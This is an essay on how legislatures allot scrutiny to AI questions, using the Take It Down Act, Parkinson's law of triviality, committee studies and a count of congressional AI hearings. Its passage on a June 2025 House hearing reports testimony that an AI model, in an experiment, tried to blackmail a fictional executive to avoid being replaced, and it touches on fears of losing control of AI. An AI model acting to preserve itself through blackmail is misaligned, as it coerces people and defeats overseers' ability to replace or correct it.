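# Why legislatures scrutinize small AI questions closely and consequential ones barely at all

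## What is legislative scrutiny, and how can it be measured against the stakes?

Legislative scrutiny is legislators' examination of a decision they can still change, stop or correct. The decision may be a bill, a single clause in a bill, a government contract, a permit or an agency rule. Russell and James (2023), in *Parliamentary scrutiny*, describe this work as central to UK politics, and it is also a core task of the US Congress.

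Legislators have limited time, and someone has to decide which questions get it. One complaint is that legislatures examine small questions about artificial intelligence (AI) closely and let large ones through with little scrutiny, much like the committee in C. Northcote Parkinson's satire that approves a reactor quickly and argues about a bicycle shed. Testing this complaint requires measuring both scrutiny and stakes, meaning how much a decision matters. Both are harder to measure than they sound, as one bill's path through Congress shows.

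### One bill, from introduction to signature

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person, including realistic AI fakes, without that person's consent. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

Any member can introduce a bill, and at that point colleagues learn only that it exists and what its text is. According to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, a first version of this bill reached the Senate in June 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee replaced its text in July, and the full Senate passed it with a further amendment in December. It was then dropped from a year-end spending package and died when that Congress ended. The sponsors tried again in January 2025 with companion bills, S. 146 in the Senate and H.R. 633 in the House.

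The chamber then refers the bill to the committee that covers its subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. The committee chair picks the few that get formal attention. Most of the filtering happens at this stage. A chair can set a bill aside by doing nothing, and no one has to examine that decision. The chair's choice is one form of agenda control, the power to decide what a legislature considers, when, and in what package.

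The Senate committee held S. 146 for four weeks. On February 13, Senator Lisa Murkowski asked for unanimous consent to take the bill out of committee and pass it, and nobody objected. The proceeding takes up a few sentences in the Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript of both chambers, followed by the text of the bill. The Senate may have given the bill almost no scrutiny, but the short record doesn't prove it. Any one senator could have blocked the request by objecting, so all hundred offices had a reason to read the bill first, though the transcript doesn't record how many did.

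The House took longer. On March 26 a subcommittee held a hearing, a session where members question witnesses, on online harms in general. Members can learn a lot at a hearing, but they cannot amend a bill there, and a bill can advance without one. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025) lists four witnesses: two from organizations that fight sexual exploitation, one from a conservative policy institute, and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce the law. President Trump had just dismissed Slaughter, which Democrats considered unlawful.

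The full committee met on April 8 for the markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Members have more room to change a bill at markup than at any other stage. Casper (2025), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight*, counted five amendments from Democrats, none of which succeeded. One would have delayed the law until the president reinstated two FTC commissioners. Another would have attached a separate bill on children's online safety. A third dealt with people who impersonate victims to file false takedown requests, and the committee rejected it by voice vote. The committee then approved the bill 49 to 1.

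According to the minority's statement in the committee report, every amendment failed because the majority had made clear that it would accept none. It wanted the exact text the Senate had passed. That position is defensible, because both chambers must agree to identical words before a bill can go to the president. Any change would have sent this bill back to the Senate, and it had already failed once. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) reported that Representative Gus Bilirakis said adding the children's safety bill would "kill" it. As a result, the committee could not change the text in the session meant for amending it.

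On April 28 the House took up the Senate's bill under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025) shows that every member who spoke was in favor. The committee filed its written report the same day, still without a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. The vote was 409 to 2, and the bill became law on May 19, according to *S. 146* on the tracking site Legisletter. Lia Holland of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told The Washington Post that the act was "well-intentioned but poorly drafted", and predicted that people would use it to remove legitimate material they disliked. The failed amendment on false requests had addressed a version of that worry, but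 no one mentioned it on the floor.

### Three other routes

Many decisions never follow this path. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, with debate limited to 20 hours. The two chambers first adopt a budget resolution that gives certain committees fiscal targets. Those committees write provisions to meet the targets, and the budget committees usually combine them into one large bill. A provision whose budgetary effect is merely incidental can be struck out under the Byrd rule, and the Senate's parliamentarian checks the text for such provisions beforehand. The parliamentarian may review a clause closely, but only to judge whether it belongs in a budget bill, not whether it is wise. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) counts 24 reconciliation laws since 1980. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on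 state AI laws as part of a reconciliation bill.

A must-pass bill is one that leaders feel bound to enact, so legislators attach other measures to it. The annual defense authorization is the standard example. With the 794-page 2025 edition, Congress had enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives that reliability as one reason the bill so often includes legislation from other committees' jurisdictions. Those committees sometimes agree by letter to waive their own review of the text, though they can still object late in the process. In December 2025, members of the Senate Commerce Committee objected to a clause on military flights near Washington's Reagan airport, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate sends annual defense bill to Trump’s desk before Christmas* (2025). The Senate passed the bill 77 to 20. A senator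 who dislikes one clause has to weigh it against a military pay raise and everything else in the package.

Delegation moves the decision out of the legislature. Congress passes a statute and authorizes an agency to fill in the details through rules, which can bind the public as firmly as the statute does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Congress can still hold hearings on a rule, repeal it, or rewrite the underlying law. An older edition of the same primer defends delegation as a way to save legislators time, so that they can attend to "big picture" questions and leave the technical ones to people who know more about them, though legislators may not use the time that way.

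### Attention, scrutiny and what the counts miss

Attention is talk about a subject, while scrutiny requires a decision that is still open and legislators who can affect it. The Take It Down Act got plenty of attention when the president endorsed it in an address to Congress and the First Lady brought members together with young survivors, but neither event tested the bill's wording. Scrutiny can also happen without public attention, as when a committee lawyer reads a draft clause the night before a vote and gets it struck. Many cases fall in between. A hearing on the future of AI, with no bill or permit pending, is mostly attention, though members may learn something they use a year later. The April 28 House floor debate on the Take It Down Act was scrutiny only in a limited sense, since members could reject the bill but not amend it.

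Researchers can count hearings, hours, witnesses, amendments considered, and the days between when a text appears and when members vote on it, but these are all indirect measures of scrutiny.

Hearing counts depend heavily on what is counted. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* (2025) leaves out subcommittee hearings, markups, briefings and roundtables. Under those rules, the Take It Down Act had no House hearing, because its one hearing took place in a subcommittee. The same tables list four full-committee hearings in 2001 and 2002 combined for the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has one of the widest remits in Congress.

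Counting witnesses corrects some of these problems but introduces others. The House Appropriations Committee reported 72 hearings in its 2019 session and 71 in 2023, but the number of witnesses fell from 1,638 to 202. A witness count still leaves out who the witnesses were. The four witnesses on the Take It Down Act knew the harm and the enforcement agency well, but none came from a platform that would have to remove content or from a group worried about wrongful removals.

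Counting hours has a similar weakness, because it includes debate that does little to examine a bill's text. Casper reports that the Take It Down Act took up hours of a four-hour markup, while most of the other technology bills, including measures on router security and semiconductor supply, advanced by voice vote with little discussion. Much of the argument over the Act was about the dismissed FTC commissioners, which raised a fair question about whether anyone would enforce the law but hardly examined what the law said.

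The number of days between text and vote depends on which version of the text you count from. The Senate passed S. 146 in 28 days, counting from that bill's introduction, or 240 days, counting from the introduction of the first version. The longer figure is fairer to the senators who worked on the bill in 2024, although the wording had changed in the meantime. The measure can be very misleading for a large package, because a clause added on the last night is counted as being as old as the rest of the bill.

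Amendment counts record attempts to change a text, and members sometimes offer amendments to make a point. The counts also leave out changes made before the period they cover. Someone who looked only at 2025 would see no changes to the bill and would miss the Senate committee's replacement of its text the previous July.

Some scrutiny leaves little public trace. The Congressional Research Service notes that members and staff assess proposals in informal briefings, and Bilirakis told the House that he had discussed the legal gap with a sheriff in his district. Counts of formal sessions exclude this work, which could in principle overturn a finding of neglect. A low count is therefore better evidence when something else supports it, such as members admitting that they had not read a clause.

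Committees also question agencies by letter, and counting letters instead of hearings can reverse the result. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, tracked hearings and public letters from House committees between 2019 and 2022. When the pandemic kept members apart in 2020, hearings to oversee the executive branch fell by 45%, while oversight letters rose by 44%. Two of their coding choices would affect a count of AI oversight. They assigned each hearing or letter one main policy area, which suits a subject like immigration better than AI, which comes up in defense, health and trade. They also counted an inquiry as oversight only if its target was the federal government, so a hearing that questioned the head of an AI company would not be counted.

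### Measuring stakes

The stakes of a decision depend on how many people it affects, how badly, how likely the harm is, and whether anyone can undo it.

Sexual deepfakes are a narrow subject, involving one kind of misuse of one kind of tool, but they are not a small question. Their scope is considerable. Representative Madeleine Dean told the House that 15% of high school students had heard of such images of children at their schools in the 2023–24 school year, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said deepfake harassment affected one in eight teenagers. Estimates of scope often conflate hearing of a case with being harmed by one. On severity, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce listed humiliation, depression, self-harm and suicide. The probability is hardly in dispute, since the harm is already happening. It is also hard to reverse, because copies can circulate for the rest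 of a victim's life.

The stakes are harder to judge when legislators decide whether developers must test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangerous abilities before release. The worst outcome might affect everyone and be irreversible, but its probability is a matter of judgment. If one legislator puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in a hundred thousand, their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. They may also differ over values, such as how to weigh a certain injury to a known person against a possible injury to millions, or whether slower medical research counts as a harm of regulation. The stakes of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, are even harder to judge. A preemption clause injures nobody directly, and its stakes depend on what the displaced laws would have done, including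 laws that no state has yet written.

Careful people can therefore rank AI questions differently. The safest comparisons are those that hold even when the assumed probabilities change a lot. If a ranking depends on one disputed number, so does any charge of misplaced attention based on that ranking.

### Two standards for "too little"

Suppose that everyone agreed on the stakes. "Too little scrutiny" could still mean two things.

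The first standard is that scrutiny time should be proportional to the stakes. The Hansard Society, a British research body that studies Parliament, relies on something like it when it complains about statutory instruments, the regulations that UK ministers make under powers in existing acts. It finds "no sensible correlation" between what an instrument contains and how much scrutiny it receives. An advantage of this standard is that outsiders can roughly check it against the public record. Its weakness is that time spent on scrutiny has no value in itself. Some momentous decisions are already about as good as a committee could make them, so more hours would do little to improve them.

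The second standard gives the next hour to the question where it would improve the outcome most. An invented example shows how far the two can part. Decision A has stakes of 100, in whatever unit one likes, and a 0.1% chance that another hour of scrutiny improves it. Decision B has stakes of 5 and a 4% chance. If an improvement is worth the full stakes, which is a simplification, the expected gain from the hour is

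- for A: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1
- for B: 5 × 0.04 = 0.2

Under the proportional standard, a committee with 21 hours would have spent 20 on A and one on B, the smaller question.

This does not justify spending the whole week on B. Early hours tend to catch the obvious faults, so the chance of a further improvement drops over time. Once that chance falls below 2%, another hour on B is worth less than 0.1, and the committee should turn to A.

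The second standard, though, can seem to excuse neglect that the rules cause. A's chance of 0.1% may be low because the decision is sound, because the subject is too difficult for the committee, or because leaders have closed the text to amendment. In the last case, members could do nothing about A, so by this standard they were right to work on B. But if leaders opened the text and the chance rose to 1%, the same hour on A would be worth 1.0, five times its value on B. The verdict therefore depends on whether one is judging how members used their time under the rules they had or judging the rules themselves.

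No legislature records the chance that an hour of scrutiny would have improved a decision, so the nearest evidence is whether members were free to amend the text and whether the time they spent changed anything. The Take It Down Act's markup was long, but it does poorly on this test because the majority had decided beforehand not to change the wording.

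## Do committees really spend longest on the smallest items?

The best-known account of committees that neglect large items for small ones is satire. In *Parkinson's Law*, a 1957 book of mock social science, Parkinson describes a finance committee considering three agenda items. In the American edition, the committee approves a $10 million atomic reactor in two and a half minutes. It then spends 45 minutes on a $2,350 bicycle shed for the clerical staff, a discussion that might save $300. Finally, members argue for an hour and a quarter about coffee for a welfare committee's meetings, which costs $57 a year, then ask for more information and put off the decision. The London edition changes the sums to £10 million, £350 and £21 but keeps the times.

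Four of the eleven members, including the chairman, do not know what a reactor is, and three more do not know what it is for. Only two, Isaacson and Brickworth, have any idea what one should cost. Isaacson says he would have preferred other contractors, but the chairman answers that the committee has already paid for advice and would have to pay as much again if it switched. Brickworth has better questions, such as why the estimate is exactly $10 million, but he says nothing because he would first have to explain reactors to colleagues who will not admit their ignorance. The shed is the next item, and some members come to it uneasy about how little they have contributed.

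The main contract was still unsigned, so the committee could have changed or stopped the project. A 1% cut in the estimate would have saved $100,000, more than 300 times what members hoped to save on the shed.

Parkinson called this the Law of Triviality: the time a committee gives an item is "in inverse proportion to the sum involved". Read literally, the law makes time multiplied by money the same for every item:

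time × sum = constant

Debate times in Parkinson's own story are not inversely proportional to the sums involved. If they were, and a $2,350 shed took 45 minutes, the reactor would take about 0.6 seconds and the coffee about 31 hours. The story fits a looser rule, that smaller sums get longer debates, but Parkinson supposes that below some amount members find the money beneath their notice. He guesses that this amount is roughly what a member would lose on a bet or give to charity.

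He had no data for any of this. The chapter attributes earlier research to a Dr. Guggenheim, who it says was lucky to escape from a conference in his underwear, and proposes further research at racecourses and in Methodist chapels. According to the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog, experiments confirmed the book's claim that people take longer over the same task when they have more time, but researchers did not show the same interest in the other chapters. One exception is *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008), which examines his claim that cabinets stop working well once they have more than about 20 members.

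Many people believe the law of triviality because they have sat through such a meeting. ICMA, an association of local government managers, describes governing boards that discuss the office supplies budget for what feels like hours, then pass a multimillion-dollar capital budget with little discussion. The complaint predates Parkinson. In August 1890, *Trivialities*, in The Hospital, protested that a House of Lords committee was filling its mind with "petty details" and neglecting momentous questions. It also blamed witnesses who used the inquiry to attack a particular hospital, a cause missing from Parkinson's story. These accounts show that such meetings happen, but not how often. People probably remember an absurd argument about printer paper better than a long, dull discussion of the capital budget.

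### Jordan's count

Jordan (1979), in *A Note on Committee Behaviour Patterns*, checked the law against the minutes of one standing committee of a local authority in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Between August 1977 and July 1978 the committee met 22 times and spent 2,445 minutes on 315 agenda items, an average of just under eight minutes each.

Jordan found no correlation between how trivial an item was and how long members discussed it. An item involving 3,000 Rhodesian dollars and one involving 7.8 million each took about 25 minutes. An item of 93,000 dollars took two minutes, while one of 74,000 took 35. Jordan reports only these four prices and no correlation coefficient, so readers cannot check whether there is a weak correlation across the other 311 items. Still, these four are hard to reconcile with any strict version of Parkinson's law.

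The length of the agenda predicted the time much better.

| Items on the agenda | Meetings | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 7 | 25.9 |
| 6–10 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 11–15 | 4 | 8.7 |
| 16–20 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 21–25 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 26–30 | 2 | 5.8 |
| More than 30 | 1 | 4.5 |

Jordan's explanation is that members unconsciously talk longer when they see a short agenda, and that the chairman loosens control. Members also added items to short agendas. At regular meetings they could raise matters from other committees' minutes, and two-thirds of the 39 items they added this way came up at meetings with shorter-than-average agendas.

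None of the seven meetings in the table's top row was one of the committee's regular ones. Officials may have called some of them because a matter was difficult, in which case the difficulty would explain both the long discussion and the short agenda. But the committee also spent less time per item on longer agendas in its 12 regular meetings, which had between 12 and 34 items and all lasted between 100 and 180 minutes. It had nearly 12 minutes per item at the meeting with the shortest agenda and about four and a half at the one with the longest. A second committee of the same authority, which averaged 46 items per agenda, spent about five minutes on each item when it had 30 and three minutes when it had 55.

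So an item's share of time depended partly on what else was on the agenda. That gives whoever sets the agenda some control over scrutiny, even if they have no view on the item. A large or difficult item may get only five minutes because the agenda is crowded. Jordan did not assume that longer discussions were better, since a long agenda can create urgency and make a debate more incisive.

Jordan thought the more probable reason some items took longer was that members talked more about subjects they understood well. This is only a suggestion, because Jordan did not measure what members understood. Inferring that members understood an item from the fact that they discussed it at length would be circular. A proper test would have to ask them before the meeting how well they understood each item.

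Evidence from one local committee is not enough to establish how legislatures behave. Jordan compared the time spent on each item with the money involved, but money is a poor measure of stakes when a decision costs the authority little and affects residents greatly. The minutes also omit earlier work, so the $7.8 million item may have had months of preparation before its 25 minutes in committee. National legislators have staff to read texts for them and parties that can gain from a public fight.

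### Later evidence from boards, councils and experiments

Later research bears on the law only indirectly. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) coded a year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, covering 155 board meetings and 247 board committee meetings. Boards rejected management's proposals, wholly or partly, in 1% of cases on business issues and 4.5% on personnel and benefits. Only 1% of the issues they discussed concerned strategy. At one company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board as an update. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

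This sounds like Parkinson's committee, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach mostly counted issues, not minutes of discussion, and they caution that they cannot tell how valuable the time spent on each kind of issue was. There are also good reasons for the difference in rejections, since a board hires a chief executive to make business decisions but needs to look harder at benefits, where managers may have a personal interest. The boards did sometimes challenge large decisions. Two of them thought the annual budget needed substantial cuts. One made its chief executive write a new budget, and the other gave way when its chief executive treated the demand as close to a vote of no confidence.

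Ethics boards that review medical research are a closer parallel to the reactor and the bicycle shed. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, while half the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Any board member can edit a consent form without the expertise needed to weigh the risks of an unfamiliar treatment. But the form is important because it tells patients what they are agreeing to, and checking it is one of the boards' central legal duties. The boards also criticized research designs fairly often, which suggests they did not avoid everything technical.

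In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) used speech recognition and language models to analyze 25,414 council meetings in 115 California cities, far more material than Jordan had. The average meeting lasted three hours and covered 13 or 14 issues, and 87% of votes were unanimous. Land use and zoning had the highest share of close votes, and more members of the public spoke when it was on the agenda. People seem drawn here to a subject that is both easy to picture and important. Most residents can picture a new apartment block on their street, and decisions about where people may build homes are among the most important a city makes.

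Martin and Venugopal measured how speaking time was divided among topics but did not compare it with the cost or consequences of each item, so their results do not test the law. But their methods would make a much larger version of Jordan's test practical. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses similar tools to separate the speakers in 1,567 council meetings, about 2,600 hours of audio. A researcher could match such recordings to the sums printed on the agendas, though rating how well members understood each item would take more work.

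Laboratory experiments suggest a possible mechanism. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, describes a common bias toward information that all members already share. That would help explain Brickworth's silence, since nobody else at the table could take up his doubts about the estimate, while everyone had an opinion on coffee. But the bias depends on what members know in common rather than on the size of the item, so a group of nuclear engineers might have talked about the reactor all afternoon.

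In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2025) studied individuals who could choose between options immediately or gather more information first. Participants gathered too much when they needed little and too little when they needed a lot. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they reported that these errors cost participants 10% to 25% of their potential payoffs, and that people tended to improve with practice. If committees made the same mistake, they would divide their time too evenly. They could still spend longer on the reactor than on the shed, but not long enough, which would be a different failing from the one Parkinson described.

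### Small questions and easy questions

In Parkinson's story, the cheaper an item is, the better members understand it, so the story cannot show whether they talked about the shed because it was small or because they could picture it. Telling these explanations apart requires questions that are large but easy to picture, or small but hard to picture.

| | Easy to picture | Hard to picture |
|---|---|---|
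| **Small question** | Both explanations predict a long debate | Size predicts a long debate, understanding a short one |
| **Large question** | Size predicts a short debate, understanding a long one | Both explanations predict a short debate |

AI questions differ in how much they matter and in how easy they are to picture. Whether congressional offices may use a chatbot to draft replies to constituents is a small question that any member can picture. The file format for labels on AI-generated images is also a fairly small question, but few members could discuss it for long. An AI system that could shut down a city's power supply would raise a large question that needs little explanation. A clause overriding state AI laws may matter just as much but is far harder to picture.

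If size determines how long committees debate a question, small AI questions will always get the most time, however well the large ones are explained. If understanding determines it, a large question can get the most time once members have a concrete case in front of them. Making a question easier to picture without changing its stakes should therefore increase scrutiny only if understanding drives debate. A rise in scrutiny after a dramatic incident would be weak evidence for this, because an incident can also change members' estimate of the danger or put pressure on them to be seen acting.

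The markup of the Take It Down Act partly tests whether committees spend longest on the smallest items or on the ones they understand most easily. Sexual deepfakes are easy to picture, and they took up far more of the session than most of the other technology bills. They probably weren't the smallest question on the agenda, so ease of understanding explains the long debate better than size does. But party conflict over the FTC could also explain it on its own. The subjects that have filled AI hearings offer a broader comparison, though members' limited attention affects those too.

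People can also picture a question without understanding it. The members of Parkinson's committee all felt competent to discuss the shed, and one suggested asbestos for the roof because it might be cheaper. The others argued about cost and whether the staff deserved a shed at all, but nobody asked whether asbestos was safe.

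## Which AI questions have filled congressional hearings?

No one appears to have published a count of congressional AI hearings since 2023 by subject. The closest substitute is a count of witnesses in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses testified on general AI governance, more than on any other subject, and 74 on national security and defense. In the House alone, 36 testified on finance and economic policy, 29 on modernizing government and 20 on "user risks, rights, and protections", the heading most likely to cover harms to individuals. Only three testified on energy.

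By these counts, broad questions drew more witnesses than narrow ones, but the headings are too wide to support firm conclusions. A witness on national security may have discussed chip exports, cyberattacks or drones, and none of the twelve headings counts deepfakes, chatbots, copyright, preemption or catastrophic risk separately. The totals also combine nine years, so they don't show when each subject came up. The number of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar, and was 102 in 2025.

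### From rules for AI to the race with China

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Chamber of Progress' *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*, lawmakers at the hearing raised deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and job losses, and some suggested that AI tools should need a license. Counting hearings by title would put all of this under general rules for AI.

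In December 2023 Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group with corporate partners, published an analysis of testimony from 28 AI hearings that year, using an AI model to sort what people said by topic. Its summary, *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023), reports that Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats more often brought up discrimination, misinformation and labor. It also reports that lawmakers began the year by playing deepfake audio clips and discussing a new federal agency for AI, and ended it by examining specific harms sector by sector.

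The group describes that change as Congress getting "up to speed". Its members' interests may influence that judgment, since some companies had requested roughly this kind of regulation by sector. At the May hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery had asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. A move toward specific harms could mean that legislators had learned more, or that they had dropped the larger question of whether the most capable systems should require a license.

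Hearings on specific uses of AI continued into 2024. On January 10, one Senate committee discussed AI in government services, and another heard from media executives about AI and journalism (Akin Gump, *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024*, 2024).

By 2025 the main subject had changed again. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (R Street Institute, 2025), written by a witness at three House hearings that spring, compares the Altman hearing with "Winning the AI Race", a Senate Commerce Committee hearing held almost exactly two years later. Senators had discussed licenses, audits and an international regulator in 2023, but at the later hearing Senator Ted Cruz and many colleagues wanted to beat China and complained about European and state regulation. Altman testified at both, and at the second he called a requirement for prior approval "disastrous". The R Street Institute is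 a free-market think tank that wants Congress to limit state AI laws, so it welcomed the change, but the titles of the two hearings support its description.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, beginning with Altman's testimony. The hearings had 21 witnesses and produced 15 hours of recorded testimony. Three dealt with rules for AI in general. The others covered journalism, deepfakes in elections, and the views of people who had worked inside AI companies.

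Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of testimony into recurring themes. The text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix names all 21 witnesses. It lists eight only as technology industry, three as combining an industry role with research, and two as having left the industry, so 13 had some industry connection. Three others came from the media business and one from state government. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses across all AI hearings rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in 2025.

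Leach found that senators took up three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that no one can stop it, and that American companies developing it serve American values. The senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman said that AI tools might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also dismissed some experts' proposal to pause development because he did not think a pause would happen.

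The study is openly critical of the industry. Leach treats AI as partly a marketing term, holds that AI models copy rather than learn, and set out to find ideas that serve the companies' interests. It is not surprising that 15 hours of testimony contained some. Leach quotes examples of each idea but does not count how often it came up or how often someone disputed it. The study is better evidence of what senators were willing to repeat than of how they divided their time.

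Critics can agree that Congress neglects the consequential AI questions and still disagree about which questions those are. Leach objects that talk of future systems crowded out existing harms, such as discrimination, faulty outputs and the environmental damage from data centers. Someone worried about superhuman AI could read the same transcripts and complain that the senators spent too long on journalism.

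### A year of hearing titles

For the later period, the online tracker *Hearings* lists committee meetings with AI in the title or in the committee's name. Its 40 entries run from March 25, 2025, to May 21, 2026. Fifteen can't be used to count AI hearings by subject, which leaves 25 hearings. Of the 15, two had not yet taken place when the tracker listed them, and five appear only because a subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, including one on the stone slab industry. Four are business meetings, in which Senate committees vote on bills, and four are listed by bill number.

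The table counts each hearing once, under the main subject of its title, and counts an AI "race" as competition with China. The last column adds six hearings from the same period that are missing from the tracker. The R Street Institute describes three of them, on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on state and European regulation, and on the federal government's use of AI. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists two more from September 2025, on preemption and on finance. The sixth is a House hearing on China from June 2025.

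| Main subject | On the tracker | With six more hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Competition with China | 5 | 7 |
| Work, training and schools | 6 | 6 |
| Uses in health, finance and other fields | 5 | 6 |
| AI policy or the future of AI in general | 3 | 3 |
| Energy and data centers | 2 | 2 |
| Chatbots | 2 | 2 |
| State and European AI laws | 0 | 2 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |
| Biosecurity | 1 | 1 |
| Government use | 0 | 1 |
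| Deepfakes | 0 | 0 |
| Superhuman AI or loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **31** |

Of the 31 hearings, two were about chatbots or deepfakes, the subjects critics most likely have in mind when they accuse Congress of dwelling on small questions. Thirteen were about competition with China or the future of work, neither of which is small by any of the usual measures. No hearing's title mentions superhuman AI. The hearing closest to the subject of catastrophic risk was one on AI and biosecurity in December 2025.

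A different sample could easily change the order. All six hearings on work and schools come from one series, "Building an AI-Ready America", that a single House committee planned for 2026. If the committee's chair had chosen another theme, the subject would not appear in the table. Energy probably deserves a higher place, because committees also discuss it in hearings that do not mention AI in the title. EESI (2025), an environmental policy institute, counted 25 hearings on climate, energy and the environment in March and April 2025 and listed electricity use by AI and data centers among the major themes. The tracker also stops in May 2026, so it misses later hearings. In June 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026), senators heard testimony on the risks that the AI industry poses to the economy.

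Titles can also make a hearing look narrower than it was. At the Senate's September 2025 hearing on chatbots' harm to children, Blumenthal called for safeguards for minors and for companies to test their systems before release. Such testing is also one of the main proposals for dealing with dangerous frontier models.

None of the 25 titles on the tracker names a bill. The sessions that do name one are among the eight removed in sorting, and they show that AI can reach a vote alongside other subjects. One business meeting in April 2025 led with a bill to make daylight saving time permanent, and another in July led with limits on facial recognition. Members at these sessions had a text to approve or reject, so the sessions came closer to scrutiny than most of the hearings in the table.

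### Members on superhuman AI

A June 2025 House hearing is strong evidence against the view that Congress ignores the largest questions about AI. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) met for an hour and forty minutes, and its members discussed much more than China, though the title of the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), gives little hint of this.

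Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, began his opening statement by contrasting a paralyzed stroke patient who could speak again with the help of AI with a chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents. He later introduced artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention, by playing a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He said developers should not release AI until people know it is safe, and that he was writing a bill to require AGI to follow human values and the law. This large question was now easy to picture, like Parkinson's bicycle shed, and several members pursued it.

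The witnesses treated the danger as serious. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described a race with China for commercial and military advantage and a second race, toward superintelligence, that he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress to create a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an experiment in which the company's model, Claude, tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it.

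Representative Nathaniel Moran asked how the United States could use AI systems that do their own research and development while keeping China from doing the same. Clark answered that no one would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail designing its successor. Beall called an AGI that builds its own successors the "red line". Representative Ro Khanna then asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses. Clark thought it was too early, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He expected powerful AI to arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

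Khanna's questions came closest to examining a choice that Congress could make. But members had five minutes each, and they also had to cover smuggled chips, electricity, immigration, jobs and a proposed ban on state AI laws. Representative Jill Tokuda used most of her time on agency budgets and on who should pay for infrastructure. She then asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent power that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

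*Washington is waking up to AGI*, a report on the hearing in the newsletter Transformer, called the members' grasp of the subject "unthinkable just months ago" but acknowledged that the hearing was mostly about beating China. It quoted Representative Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Fear may lead members to examine a later bill more closely, but the committee was not amending a bill at the hearing.

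By contrast, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing in March 2026 called "Less Hype, More Help", which Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios and toward uses in health care, manufacturing and robotics. That choice was defensible for members who thought AI's benefits were more certain than a catastrophe.

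A month later, on April 16, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives and academics on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, reports that one member worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another asked whether it should be illegal for AI to create pornographic images in someone's likeness. The Take It Down Act had already made it a crime to publish such images, which is different from creating them.

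The same discussion also covered military uses of AI. Representative John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. Representative Yassamin Ansari raised the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's energy use. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill anyone, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

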